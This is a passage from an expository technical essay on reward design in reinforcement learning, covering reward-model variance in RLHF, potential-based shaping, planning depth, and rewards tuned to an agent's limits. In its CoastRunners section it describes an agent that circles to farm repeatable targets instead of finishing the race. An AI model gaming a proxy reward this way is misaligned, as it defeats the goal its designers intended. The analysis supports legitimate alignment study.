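The squeezed reward would do no harm in best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, so it uses only the ranking. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduces an accuracy test for reward models and reports results that fit this contrast between best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Scores on the test strongly predicted performance in best-of-N sampling, but in reinforcement learning, performance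 also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family.

High variance isn't sufficient either. When Razin and colleagues compared four publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the true reward. In their preliminary tests, multiplying every reward by a constant did not change this pattern. Scaling up the rewards increases the variance, but it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. It therefore helps a softmax chooser with a fixed β more reliably than it helps a learner.

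### What later work adds

*MMR1*, published later in 2025, supports the link between variance and speed. It proves that for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, the expected improvement from training on a prompt is at least proportional to the variance of its rewards. This adds a lower limit on the speed of learning to the upper limit from Razin and colleagues, although the proof leaves out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

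Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, use the link to speed up training. For each group of sampled answers, they replace the rewards with ones that keep the same average and order but have the largest possible variance within a fixed range. They report that training was significantly more efficient than with GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. GRPO already divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which would cancel a uniform stretch, so the gain must come from changing the relative spacing of the rewards.

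However, the new spacing can create ties. On a scale from 0 to 3, four equally likely answers worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 get rewards of 3, 3, 0 and 0. The learner quickly moves away from the two worst answers, but the rewards in that group don't favour the best answer over the second-best.

Variance and the action gap can therefore move in opposite directions, as they also do in the three-option example. When an agent picks A, B and C equally often, the proxy speeds up learning, because raising B from 2 to 2.9 moves it further from C and increases the variance from 1.56 to 1.94. Once the agent has stopped picking C and splits its choices evenly between A and B, the proxy slows learning down, because the variance is 0.0025 with the proxy and 0.25 with the true reward.

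In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that such stalls can last arbitrarily long. In their simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. If the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the best one, the learner puts nearly all its probability on the mediocre one. The reward variance then collapses, which makes the gradient collapse too. A proxy that scores the mediocre output at −1 prevents this, so the learner reaches the best output sooner than it would with the true reward.

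Initial reward variance wrongly predicts here that the model will learn faster from the true reward. If the model starts with a probability of 0.01 on the best output and 0.3 on the mediocre one, the variance is about 0.70 with the true reward and 0.04 with the proxy. Yet the model learns faster from the proxy when the best output is rare enough. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Razin and colleagues, in which low variance guarantees slow learning but high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

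Shang and colleagues also confirm that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much training with it raises true reward. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared several versions of ranking accuracy, including one that ignores errors unlikely to affect training. That version usually predicted the gain better than standard accuracy did, but no correlation reached 0.4, and some were negative.

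Some errors hardly affect training because they concern outputs the model almost never produces at the start. This protection weakens as optimisation continues. In the bound that Shang and colleagues prove, the effect stays negligible only if the initial probability of those outputs is exponentially small in the length of training.

They tested the danger of mediocre outputs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using prompts that set two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One proxy reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and nothing otherwise. When one constraint was initially much easier for the model, the half-rewards could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both proxies tended to work well. In some other cases with one much easier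 constraint, the half-rewards succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the difference in initial difficulty does not alone determine which reward is better.

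## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Changing the sizes of rewards can speed up or slow down a learner even if its options keep their ranking. In tasks with many steps, a designer can also add rewards that guide the learner at every step without changing how any two policies compare overall. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their method is the clearest case in which a distortion matters less to a more capable agent.

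### Why the added rewards cancel

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the true reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens between every pair of neighbouring brackets, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term vanishes as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent has no control over where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant. The differences between policies' returns therefore stay the same, and so does their ranking. *Reward Shaping*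 (2023), a set of course notes, points out that a nearly optimal policy therefore remains nearly optimal, and traces the result to work by Porteus in 1975.

The cancellation prevents a well-known failure. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that got a bonus for progress and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly instead of reaching its goal. With potential-based shaping, some steps around a loop may still earn a positive addition, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

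Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without assumptions about the environment, any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them by a positive constant, can make a suboptimal policy look best. Suppose an added reward gives different totals along two routes from the same state. One could then build an environment in which those routes are the only options and the slightly worse one gets the larger bonus.

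*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) showed that the converse still holds if the designer knows that some moves are impossible, such as walking through a wall, as long as different actions could lead to any two different states that could follow the current one. The converse means that any other bonus is unsafe in at least one environment the designer has not ruled out, though it may do no harm in others.

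### Where a run ends

If a run can end, the potential of its last state doesn't cancel in the proof. The usual remedy is to set Φ to 0 in every state where a run ends.

With γ = 0.99, adding 0.1 to every reward made the maze robot prefer wandering forever to leaving. Müller and Kudenko (2025) observe in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to every reward amounts to shaping with a constant potential. Here the potential is −10 everywhere, including at the exit, since 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1. If the exit has potential 0 instead, the step into it earns an extra 10 rather than 0.1. Leaving after 15 steps is then worth 10.86 and wandering forever is worth 10, so the difference is 0.86, as it was without shaping.

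Training runs also end because the designer stops them after some number of steps, H. The return then includes γᴴΦ(s_H), which depends on the agent's state at step H. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, work out when this term can change the ranking of policies. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that get there within H steps. In other tasks, the best policy stays best if H is large enough. For example, if γ = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, potentials lie between 0 and 10, and the best policy beats the next by 0.1, then 51 steps are enough. Preserving the whole ranking requires a larger H, which depends on the smallest difference between any two policies.

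This leftover term is a nuisance in training, but it also lets shaping help an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead.

### A potential that contains the answer

Suppose an agent in a corridor gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. From d steps away, the best possible return, called the optimal value V*, is 0.9ᵈ⁻¹, because the reward arrives on step d and is discounted d − 1 times. Unless it is next to the goal, an agent that looks only one step ahead sees a reward of 0 in both directions, so the true reward doesn't favour going right.

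The designer could use V* as the potential, with 0 at the goal. From three steps away, a step to the right then earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while a step to the left earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.154. The final step earns 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The same pattern holds all along the corridor, so an agent that looks one step ahead now acts optimally everywhere.

This works in any task. With V* as the potential, the best actions earn 0 and all others earn less. If outcomes involve chance, this holds on average. But a designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a guess or the solution to a simpler problem. For example, Canonaco and colleagues guided an agent through a maze of eight rooms with values calculated from a map that showed only the rooms and their connections.

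### What planning depth does to a wrong potential

Consider a planner that knows how its environment works, searches every plan of h steps, takes the first step of the best one and then plans again. Under a shaped reward, the additions cancel inside its plan, so it maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰΦ(sₕ) − Φ(s₀).

The last term is the same for every plan. The planner therefore maximises the sum of the true rewards within its horizon and γʰ times the potential of the state where its plan stops. The chess program with a limited search used its scores for queens and sheltered kings in the same way. As h grows, the planner relies more on true rewards and less on the designer's guess.

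Suppose the potential is never more than ε away from V*. If the planner used V* itself at the end of each plan, it would score every first action correctly, so using Φ instead changes each score by at most γʰε. The action it picks can then be worse than the best action by at most 2γʰε, because the planner may overrate one and underrate the other. The same mistake can recur at every later step, and adding up the discounted losses gives

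loss ≤ 2γʰε/(1 − γ).

This is a bound by Singh and Yee from the 1990s, extended from one step of planning to h steps. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the bound is 18 at depth 1, 7.0 at depth 10 and 0.1 at depth 50.

The bound limits how far the planner's return falls short of the best possible return. This shortfall is at least as large as L, the loss from distortion. The bound also covers a planner without shaping, which in effect uses a potential of 0 everywhere, so ε for that planner is the largest optimal value. With or without shaping, the shortfall shrinks towards zero with depth, so the choice of potential makes almost no difference to a deep planner's return.

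A better potential can also make up for shallower planning. Reducing ε tenfold lowers the bound by the same amount as planning 22 steps further when γ = 0.9, or 229 steps further when γ = 0.99. Canonaco and colleagues prove a similar result for value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the states that can follow it. If it starts from values of 0, it needs fewer rounds to guarantee a given accuracy when the potential is closer to V* than 0 is.

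The bound is often vacuous, meaning that it allows a loss larger than any policy could suffer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, returns lie between 0 and 10, so a bound of 18 rules nothing out. With ε = 1, the bound first drops below 10 at depth 7. In general, it is informative only when 2γʰε is smaller than the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards. A higher γ requires a deeper search. With γ = 0.99 and ε still 1, the planner needs a depth of 757 to get the bound below 0.1. Searching that deep is rarely feasible. Even with only two actions per step, there are about 10¹⁵ plans of 50 steps, so a real planner has to skip most of them or exploit some regularity in the task.

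The actual loss can be much smaller than the bound, and it needn't fall steadily. Suppose the corridor agent starts three steps from the goal, can only advance or wait, and waits if its options look equal. One potential equals V* everywhere. A faulty one differs only at the starting position, where it is 2 instead of 0.81.

| Planning depth | True return with the true reward | Loss with V* as potential | Loss with the faulty potential |
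|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 3–8 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 9 or more | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

At depth h, the faulty potential makes waiting look worth 2 × 0.9ʰ. Up to depth 8, this exceeds the 0.81 from advancing, so the agent never moves. It loses nothing by this at depths 1 and 2, because an agent with the true reward can't see the goal at those depths and doesn't move either. From depth 9, the faulty potential does no harm, although the bound at depth 9 is 9.2, more than 11 times what the agent could lose. The loss therefore rises and then falls as depth increases, even though the shaping doesn't change the ranking of policies.

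This kind of distortion therefore matters less to a planner that looks far enough ahead, though not every increase in planning depth reduces its effect. The result depends on the planner having an accurate model of its environment. If it mispredicts what its actions lead to, planning deeper does not remove that error.

### Learners and their first guesses

A potential also affects agents that learn from experience instead of planning, but for them it works as a first guess. This follows from a result in Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Suppose two Q-learners each keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of action a in state s. One starts with Q(s, a) = 0 and receives the shaped reward, while the other starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) and receives only the true reward. If both have the same experiences, their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s).

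One update is enough to see why. A Q-learner corrects an estimate in proportion to its error, which is the reward, plus γ times the best estimate for the next state, minus the current estimate. For the learner with the shaped reward, the error is

[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The other learner's estimates are higher by Φ(s′) in the next state and by Φ(s) in the current one, so its error is

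r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

The two expressions are equal. Since Φ(s) raises all the estimates for a state equally, the learners also behave alike if they choose actions using only the differences between estimates. The equivalence holds for learners that store a separate estimate for each state and action. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks, and Müller and Kudenko note that it fails for potentials that change during training.

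A Q-learner that keeps trying every action gradually overwrites its first guess with experience. So if capability means the amount of experience, the effect of a potential fades as the learner becomes more capable, much as it fades for a planner that searches deeper.

The equivalence also helps explain why Q-learning did better with the step penalty than with the goal reward in Sowerby and colleagues' corridor experiment. The step penalty is the goal reward multiplied by 20 and then shaped with a constant potential of 20. The multiplication alone makes the action gap 20 times larger, since shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. The potential explains the extra exploration because it has the same effect as starting every estimate at 20, the highest return possible under the multiplied goal reward.

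Müller and Kudenko show how much a weak learner can still depend on its starting estimates. They trained Q-learners on a 25 × 25 grid using V* as the potential, which is the best guidance a potential can give. Learners whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 improved quickly but took much longer to become steady, and starting 0.01 away from 0 fixed this. If the estimates start too high, the learner has to lower its estimate for every action before the best one stands out. If they start too low, the first mediocre action it tries looks better than the untried ones, so the learner keeps repeating that action.

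Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state can correct for badly chosen starting estimates, and Müller and Kudenko found that this also helped neural-network learners on two standard control tasks. The constant does not change the ranking of policies, so it would not affect which policy a perfect optimiser chose.

Canonaco and colleagues prove that, for policy-gradient methods, shaping is equivalent to subtracting a baseline, a standard way of reducing noise. The average direction of the updates stays the same, but a good potential makes each update less noisy, so the learner needs fewer samples to make the same progress.

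### The same ranking or only the same best policy

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, although a perfect optimiser only needs the best policy to stay the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) state in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that two reward functions rank all policies alike in a given environment exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and a change called S′-redistribution.

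S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, the designer can give a reward of 1 in both, or 2 in the first and 0 in the second. Unlike shaping, this is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only while the probabilities stay the same. If the first state's probability rises to 90%, the second scheme's average reward rises to 1.8, while the first scheme's stays at 1. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a reward function that differs from the intended one only by S′-redistribution in one environment can therefore be almost arbitrary in another.

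They also describe the larger class of changes that preserve only the set of best policies. A new reward function belongs to this class if one can assign each state a value Ψ(s) such that

average of [new reward + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal under the old reward. Ψ is then the optimal value under the new reward. The inequality says only that every other action must fall short. It doesn't say by how much, so the designer may rearrange the inferior actions freely.

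None of this harms a perfect optimiser, because it never takes an inferior action, but other agents sometimes do. If the proxy swaps the values of B and C in the three-option example, a softmax agent with β = 1 loses 0.45, because when it fails to choose A it usually ends up with C. The loss falls to 0.04 at β = 4 and to about 0.0001 at β = 10. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking, since learning algorithms often miss the best policy.

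Even that doesn't guarantee the same behaviour from every agent. Skalse and colleagues prove that an agent that applies the softmax rule to optimal long-run values behaves identically under two rewards only if they differ by potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution. Doubling the rewards keeps the ranking but makes such an agent choose the best action more often. Doubling doesn't affect a planner of limited depth, but shaping can change its behaviour, as the table shows.

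| Change to the reward | Perfect optimiser | Softmax agent | Planner of limited depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive constant | no effect | can change behaviour | no effect |
| Potential-based shaping | no effect | no effect | can change behaviour |
| S′-redistribution | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Changes that preserve only the best policies | no effect | can change behaviour | can change behaviour |

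The softmax agent here finds the optimal values but sometimes chooses a worse action, whereas the planner always chooses the action it rates highest but can't fully calculate the values. A designer who knows only that an agent is imperfect cannot tell which changes to its reward are safe.

### Bonuses that depend on the agent's actions

Many useful bonuses don't have the form of a potential. In games where points are rare, designers often reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. This helps it explore but can also change the best policy. Researchers have tried to convert such bonuses into a form that preserves the best policy, and the results show that this guarantee can make little difference to an agent that is still learning.

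Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested several methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent without bonuses rarely scores. An earlier method, from *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, gives the bonuses as usual and subtracts them all at the end of the run. Because of discounting, the deduction needed to cancel a bonus grows exponentially with the length of the run. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start requires a deduction of about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. The best policy is unchanged, but in single test runs the agent never scored a point. Another method reduced the bonuses to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonuses ran out, and never recovered.

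Their method, ADOPS, belongs to the larger class of changes, which need to preserve only the best policies. It uses the agent's running estimates of the true reward and the bonus each action will bring. If an action is worse than the agent's current behaviour by the true reward, but the bonus would make it look better, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to prevent this. It raises the bonus in the opposite case and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The total bonus can therefore depend on what the agent does, which potential-based methods rule out.

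Every version of ADOPS that Forbes and colleagues tested scored significantly higher than the earlier safe methods. The best version, which phases in the corrections as the agent's estimates improve, also beat the uncorrected bonuses (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). But ADOPS has a weaker guarantee than potentials do, because it assumes that training settles only on policies that no change to a single action would clearly improve, and that the agent's value estimates are accurate. Those estimates are least likely to be accurate early in training, when the agent has the most to gain from the bonuses.

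## Rewards chosen to make up for an agent's limits

Shaping methods that preserve the best policy restrict what may be added to the designer's reward. But if an agent cannot find the best policy anyway, preserving it does little good, and the designer may do better with whatever reward makes that particular agent behave well.

### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto posed this as an optimisation problem in 2009, with evolution in the role of the designer. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, develops it for artificial agents. The designer has an agent G, an environment M and a set of candidate rewards. With a candidate R, the agent produces some history h of observations and actions, and the designer scores that history by its true return U(h). The optimal reward is

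R* = the R that maximises E[U(h)], where h is what G does in M when given R.

R* is the candidate reward with the lowest loss from distortion, L, for this agent. If the candidates include the true reward, this lowest L is never above zero, because the designer can always keep the true reward.

The solution depends on the agent as well as the environment. Sorg borrows an example from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. Many people stay afraid of a snake even after someone tells them it is harmless. This fear prevents fatal mistakes by people who sometimes misidentify snakes, but it would be useless to someone who could identify every species at a glance.

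### Foraging with limited foresight

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested the idea on a simulated bird that hunts worms. The bird lives in a 3 × 3 grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The true reward is 1 for each worm eaten.

The bird can see the worm, learns what its actions do, and plans d steps ahead. If no worm is within d steps, all its actions look equally good and it moves at random. The bird never needs to look more than 8 steps ahead to reach the next reward, so one with a planning depth of 8 or 9 effectively has no planning limit in this environment.

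Each candidate reward combined a reward for eating with a recency bonus, and both had adjustable weights. The recency bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. It is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.98 for one last taken 50 steps ago. This bonus encourages the bird to search the corridors systematically when it can't see a route to food within its horizon.

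Sorg and colleagues looked for the best pair of weights at each planning depth from 0 to 9, and compared this tuned reward with the true reward over 200,000 steps, averaging 200 runs. The tuned reward made no difference at depth 0, where the bird doesn't plan and so acts at random whatever its reward, or from depth 8, where the true reward already produced the best possible behaviour. In between, the benefit was large. In some cases, a bird with a tuned reward did at least as well as one that had the true reward and planned two steps deeper. Because the bird has five actions, a planner that checks every plan would have to check 25 times as many to plan two steps deeper.

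### When the agent misunderstands its environment

In a second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when standing on it. It still treated what it saw as a complete description of the world, so it couldn't take into account that it had just found a corridor empty. The table compares this bird with one that acts at random and with an unbounded one that keeps track of where the worm could still be.

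| Bird | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Limited, with the true reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Limited, with the tuned reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded | 0.1153 | 9 |

With the true reward, the limited bird did about 700 times worse than chance, because it tended to get stuck exploring the same location. The tuned reward gave eating a weight of only 0.147 and the recency bonus 0.989. This reward closed about 65% of the gap to the unbounded bird, even though the limited bird's model of where food appears was as bad as before.

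Planning further ahead can even make a bird with a wrong model perform worse. In a later version of the hidden-food task in Sorg's thesis, birds that planned several steps ahead with the true reward did worse than birds that looked only one step ahead.

The third experiment added a dark room in the middle of the grid, where the bird's location sensor couldn't tell two positions apart. A bird with the true reward kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because it expected to come out on the other side sometimes, and it ate 0.0138 worms per step. This time, the candidate rewards could include a penalty for visiting places where the bird's predictions had recently been wrong, and a small bonus for actions it had seldom tried. With the best combination, the bird took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids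 the room.

Sorg and colleagues then moved the same bird to a grid with a powerful fan, which its model also represented incorrectly. The reward tuned for the dark room earned 0.0782 there, compared with 0.0806 for a reward tuned to the new grid and 0.0335 for the true reward. The tuned reward therefore also worked well in a new environment where the agent had much the same weakness. Two small grids are weak evidence, as Sorg and colleagues acknowledge, but they suggest that a reward can compensate for a type of limit and not just for one difficult place.

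None of these rewards has to preserve the best policy, and requiring them to do so can make the agent perform worse. Sorg compared potential-based shaping with a less restricted set of rewards in the board game Othello, using a planner that samples 100 possible continuations before each move. When the planner looked 2 moves ahead, the less restricted rewards had no advantage. At 16 moves, they did clearly better. At 32 moves, the best reward of each type performed about equally well. Sorg suspects that 100 samples were too few for such long continuations, leaving errors that neither type of reward could correct.

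### Does the benefit vanish as the limits are lifted?

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unbounded agent gains nothing from replacing the true reward with another, and that tuned rewards can therefore help less as the designer becomes able to build better agents. The thesis derives the first part from the definitions. The unbounded set of agents contains every possible way of behaving, so the best agent in it already gets the highest attainable true return.

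That result applies only to an unbounded agent. It doesn't imply that every improvement in an agent reduces the benefit, and in the foraging experiment the benefit first grew from zero. In another experiment, a two-jointed arm used Q-learning to learn to swing its tip above a line, with value estimates of varying resolution. A bonus for height helped at every resolution except the coarsest, where the estimates were too crude to make use of it. Finer estimates eased one limit, but the learner was still far from unbounded, and the benefit remained.

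All these comparisons ignore the cost of finding the tuned reward. In the first foraging experiment, Sorg and colleagues scored candidates by simulating 10,000 steps of the bird's life, and a designer with that much computing power might do better to let the bird plan further ahead. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, therefore distinguish two claims:

- Weak mitigation: some reward makes the limited agent do better than the true reward does, however much it costs to find.
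- Strong mitigation: under a fixed budget, an agent that spends part of its computation on finding a better reward does better than one that spends all of it on pursuing the true reward.

To test the second claim, Bratman and colleagues built agents with two components, one that chooses a reward and one that acts on it. They report that these agents did better than conventional agents in some simple environments and in Othello, under the same limit on computing time per decision. This comparison is more relevant to a designer with limited computing time, because it directly compares improving the reward with improving the optimiser. They note that weak mitigation can still be worthwhile if the designer reuses the same reward for long enough to justify the search.

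### Giving a weak agent's reward to a strong one

Sorg and colleagues chose a new reward at every depth, so the foraging curve doesn't show what would happen if a designer tuned a reward for a weak agent and then kept it for a stronger one.

Part of the answer follows from the definition of L. L is negative for the weak agent, which the reward helps, but it can't be negative for an unbounded agent, since no reward can improve on the best attainable return. L must therefore rise to at least zero as the agent becomes more capable. It ends at exactly zero if the best policies under the tuned reward are also best under the true one, as they are with potential-based shaping. Otherwise L can end above zero, which means the reward that helped the weak agent harms the unbounded one.

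An experiment in Sorg's thesis comes closest to testing this, by varying how long a Q-learner has to learn. The learner can eat worms, which are worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry them past barriers to a pond and use them as bait for fish worth 1 each. Eating worms is easy to learn, but fishing takes about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward makes worms very attractive and heavily penalises fish, reversing the designer's ranking, because the learner wouldn't have time to profit from fishing. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favours fish and penalises worms.

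Sorg plotted the progress of two learners, one with a reward tuned for 25,000 steps and the other with a reward tuned for 26,000. The first soon settled on eating worms. The second earned little until it learned to fish, then overtook the first by step 26,000. A longer-lived learner given the first reward would keep eating worms for the rest of its life.

However, a reward that does worse than another tuned reward may still do no worse than the true one. Learners given the designer's reward started fishing only when they had about 40,000 steps, even after Sorg added the most helpful constant to it. So a learner with the worm-favouring reward loses roughly nothing until then, and the loss grows with every further step. If capability means the amount of experience, this distortion helps slightly at first and later does increasing harm.

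The hidden-food reward might fail in a similar way if the designer gave it to a much better planner. The tuned reward weights eating at 0.147, so even the unbounded bird's 0.1153 worms per step would earn only 0.017 per step. A bird that repeats a cycle of n steps, never taking the same action twice in the same state within the cycle, collects 0.989 × (1 − 1/n) per step from the recency bonus. Lengthening that cycle from 20 steps to 31 adds 0.018 per step, which is more than all the food is worth. A bird that could work this out would have a reason to give up food for variety, even by walking into walls, which also counts as an action. It is unclear how much food it would lose, because eating also changes the bird's state and so adds some variety, and nobody appears to have tried the experiment.

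The reward for the dark room should be safer because its penalty depends on the bird's own prediction errors. A better sensor would almost eliminate these errors and the penalty, so the bird would be free to take the shortcut. If the designer had penalised the dark room itself, a bird with perfect vision would still go the long way round. It therefore seems better to tie a corrective reward to a measurable symptom of the agent's limit than to the places where the limit causes trouble.

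### The boat that never finished

The best-known bonus of the dangerous kind comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent they trained on this score. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there instead of finishing the race, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

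The targets help a beginner, because a boat that steers almost at random may never reach the finish but can learn to go from one target to the next. They mislead the boat only once it is good enough to hit the same ones repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing earns 50 points and each target earns 1. The course has 20 targets, while a boat that circles in the lagoon until time runs out can aim at 300. A boat that hits a share q of the targets it aims at earns 50 + 20q for racing and 300q for circling. Racing earns more until q reaches about 0.18, and circling earns more after that. If the designer cares only about finishing, the true return falls to zero at that point, and further skill only increases the reward for circling.

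Some bonuses have no such threshold. If each target disappeared for good after one hit, circling would earn at most 3 points, and the boat would gain nothing more by staying. The danger comes from bonuses that can be collected repeatedly without progress, which potential-based shaping rules out.

### Fading the bonus or learning its weight

If a bonus is useful only while the agent is weak, the designer can try to remove it as the agent improves. Some bonuses fade by themselves. One common exploration bonus is proportional to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state, so it shrinks toward zero with practice. Sorg derives another from the agent's uncertainty about its environment. The agent starts with a probability for each way the environment might work and updates these probabilities as it learns. The bonus for an action grows with how much the action's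 predicted effects differ across the remaining possibilities, and falls to zero once the agent knows what the action does.

Sorg compared the two bonuses on a game in which the agent explores a dark 4 × 4 cave, avoids hidden pits, and has one arrow with which to kill a monster. The agent gains 1 for a kill and loses 0.01 for each step. It averaged 0.266 per game with no bonus, 0.293 with the bonus based on counts, and 0.508 with the one based on uncertainty. Visit counts are a poor guide here because a breeze felt in one place is evidence about pits in several others. But even with the uncertainty bonus, the agent sometimes kept locating pits after it already knew where the monster was.

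Fading out a bonus suits limits that the agent outgrows, such as inexperience, but not permanent ones. The bird that can't see its food needs to keep exploring for as long as it lives, so removing its recency bonus would bring back its worse-than-chance behaviour. A bonus can also fade too early. That may have happened to Forbes and colleagues' agent, whose play in Montezuma's Revenge collapsed as its bonuses ran out.

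Policy-invariant explicit shaping, which Behboudian and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the bonus separate from the true reward. The agent learns one set of values from the true reward and another from the designer's advice. It chooses actions by combining the two, with a weight on the advice that declines to zero. After that, the agent uses only the values learned from the true reward, so even bad advice doesn't permanently change which policy is best. Bad advice can still waste experience before then, and the designer has to decide how quickly the weight should decline.

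Another approach is to learn the weight instead of scheduling it. Sorg's algorithm, policy gradient for reward design, treats the weights in the reward as parameters of the agent's behaviour. While the agent acts, the algorithm estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the true return, then adjusts the weights to raise it. In one test, the bird's built-in model left out the walls between the corridors. With a separate adjustable reward for every action in every situation, birds at all the planning depths tested still learned to eat at the best possible rate, although learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model. When the bird had a good model and could plan far enough ahead, adjusting the reward did not help, as the conjecture predicts.

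*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) uses two nested optimisations for a similar purpose. The inner one trains a policy on a mixture of the true reward and the designer's bonus. The outer one adjusts the mixture to increase the policy's true return, so it can reduce the weight of a harmful bonus. In principle, the method can also adapt when the agent changes, since a stronger agent would lead the outer optimisation to a different mixture. It is not guaranteed to find the best mixture, because a search by small improvements can settle on one that is better only than similar mixtures.

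Both ways of learning the weight need access to the true reward, and Sorg assumes that designers know their own preferences. This assumption is reasonable when the distortion is a deliberate bonus, as in a race where anyone can check whether the boat finished. But if the distortion is a mistake in the designer's only statement of the goal, the outer optimisation has no more accurate reward to score the agent with, so it will tune the agent to the mistake.

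## Distortions that change which option is best

If the reward function is the designer's only statement of the goal, a mistake in it may rank the wrong option highest, and a perfect optimiser of that function will then choose that option every time. The loss will still be small if the errors are small everywhere, because such errors can only change the order of options that are nearly equal in value. Errors are more dangerous when they are small in familiar situations but large in some situations that only a capable agent reaches.

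### When every reward is nearly right

Suppose the proxy reward is never wrong by more than ε at any step. The errors along a policy's path then add up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, or ε/(1 − γ). The optimiser may overrate the policy it picks by that amount and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so

loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

Here ε is an error in each reward, whereas in the bound for shaped planners it was an error in the potential. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so an error of 0.01 per step lowers the agent's return by at most 2% of that range. The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose an agent must choose permanently between an activity worth 0.509 per step and one worth 0.491. If the proxy underrates the better activity and overrates the other, each by 0.01, the agent picks the worse one and loses 0.018 per step.

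If the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward everywhere, an agent whose proxy return is δ below the best possible has a true return within 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ of the best possible. A more capable agent has a smaller δ and so a tighter guarantee. A better optimiser therefore poses little risk when the proxy is accurate everywhere.

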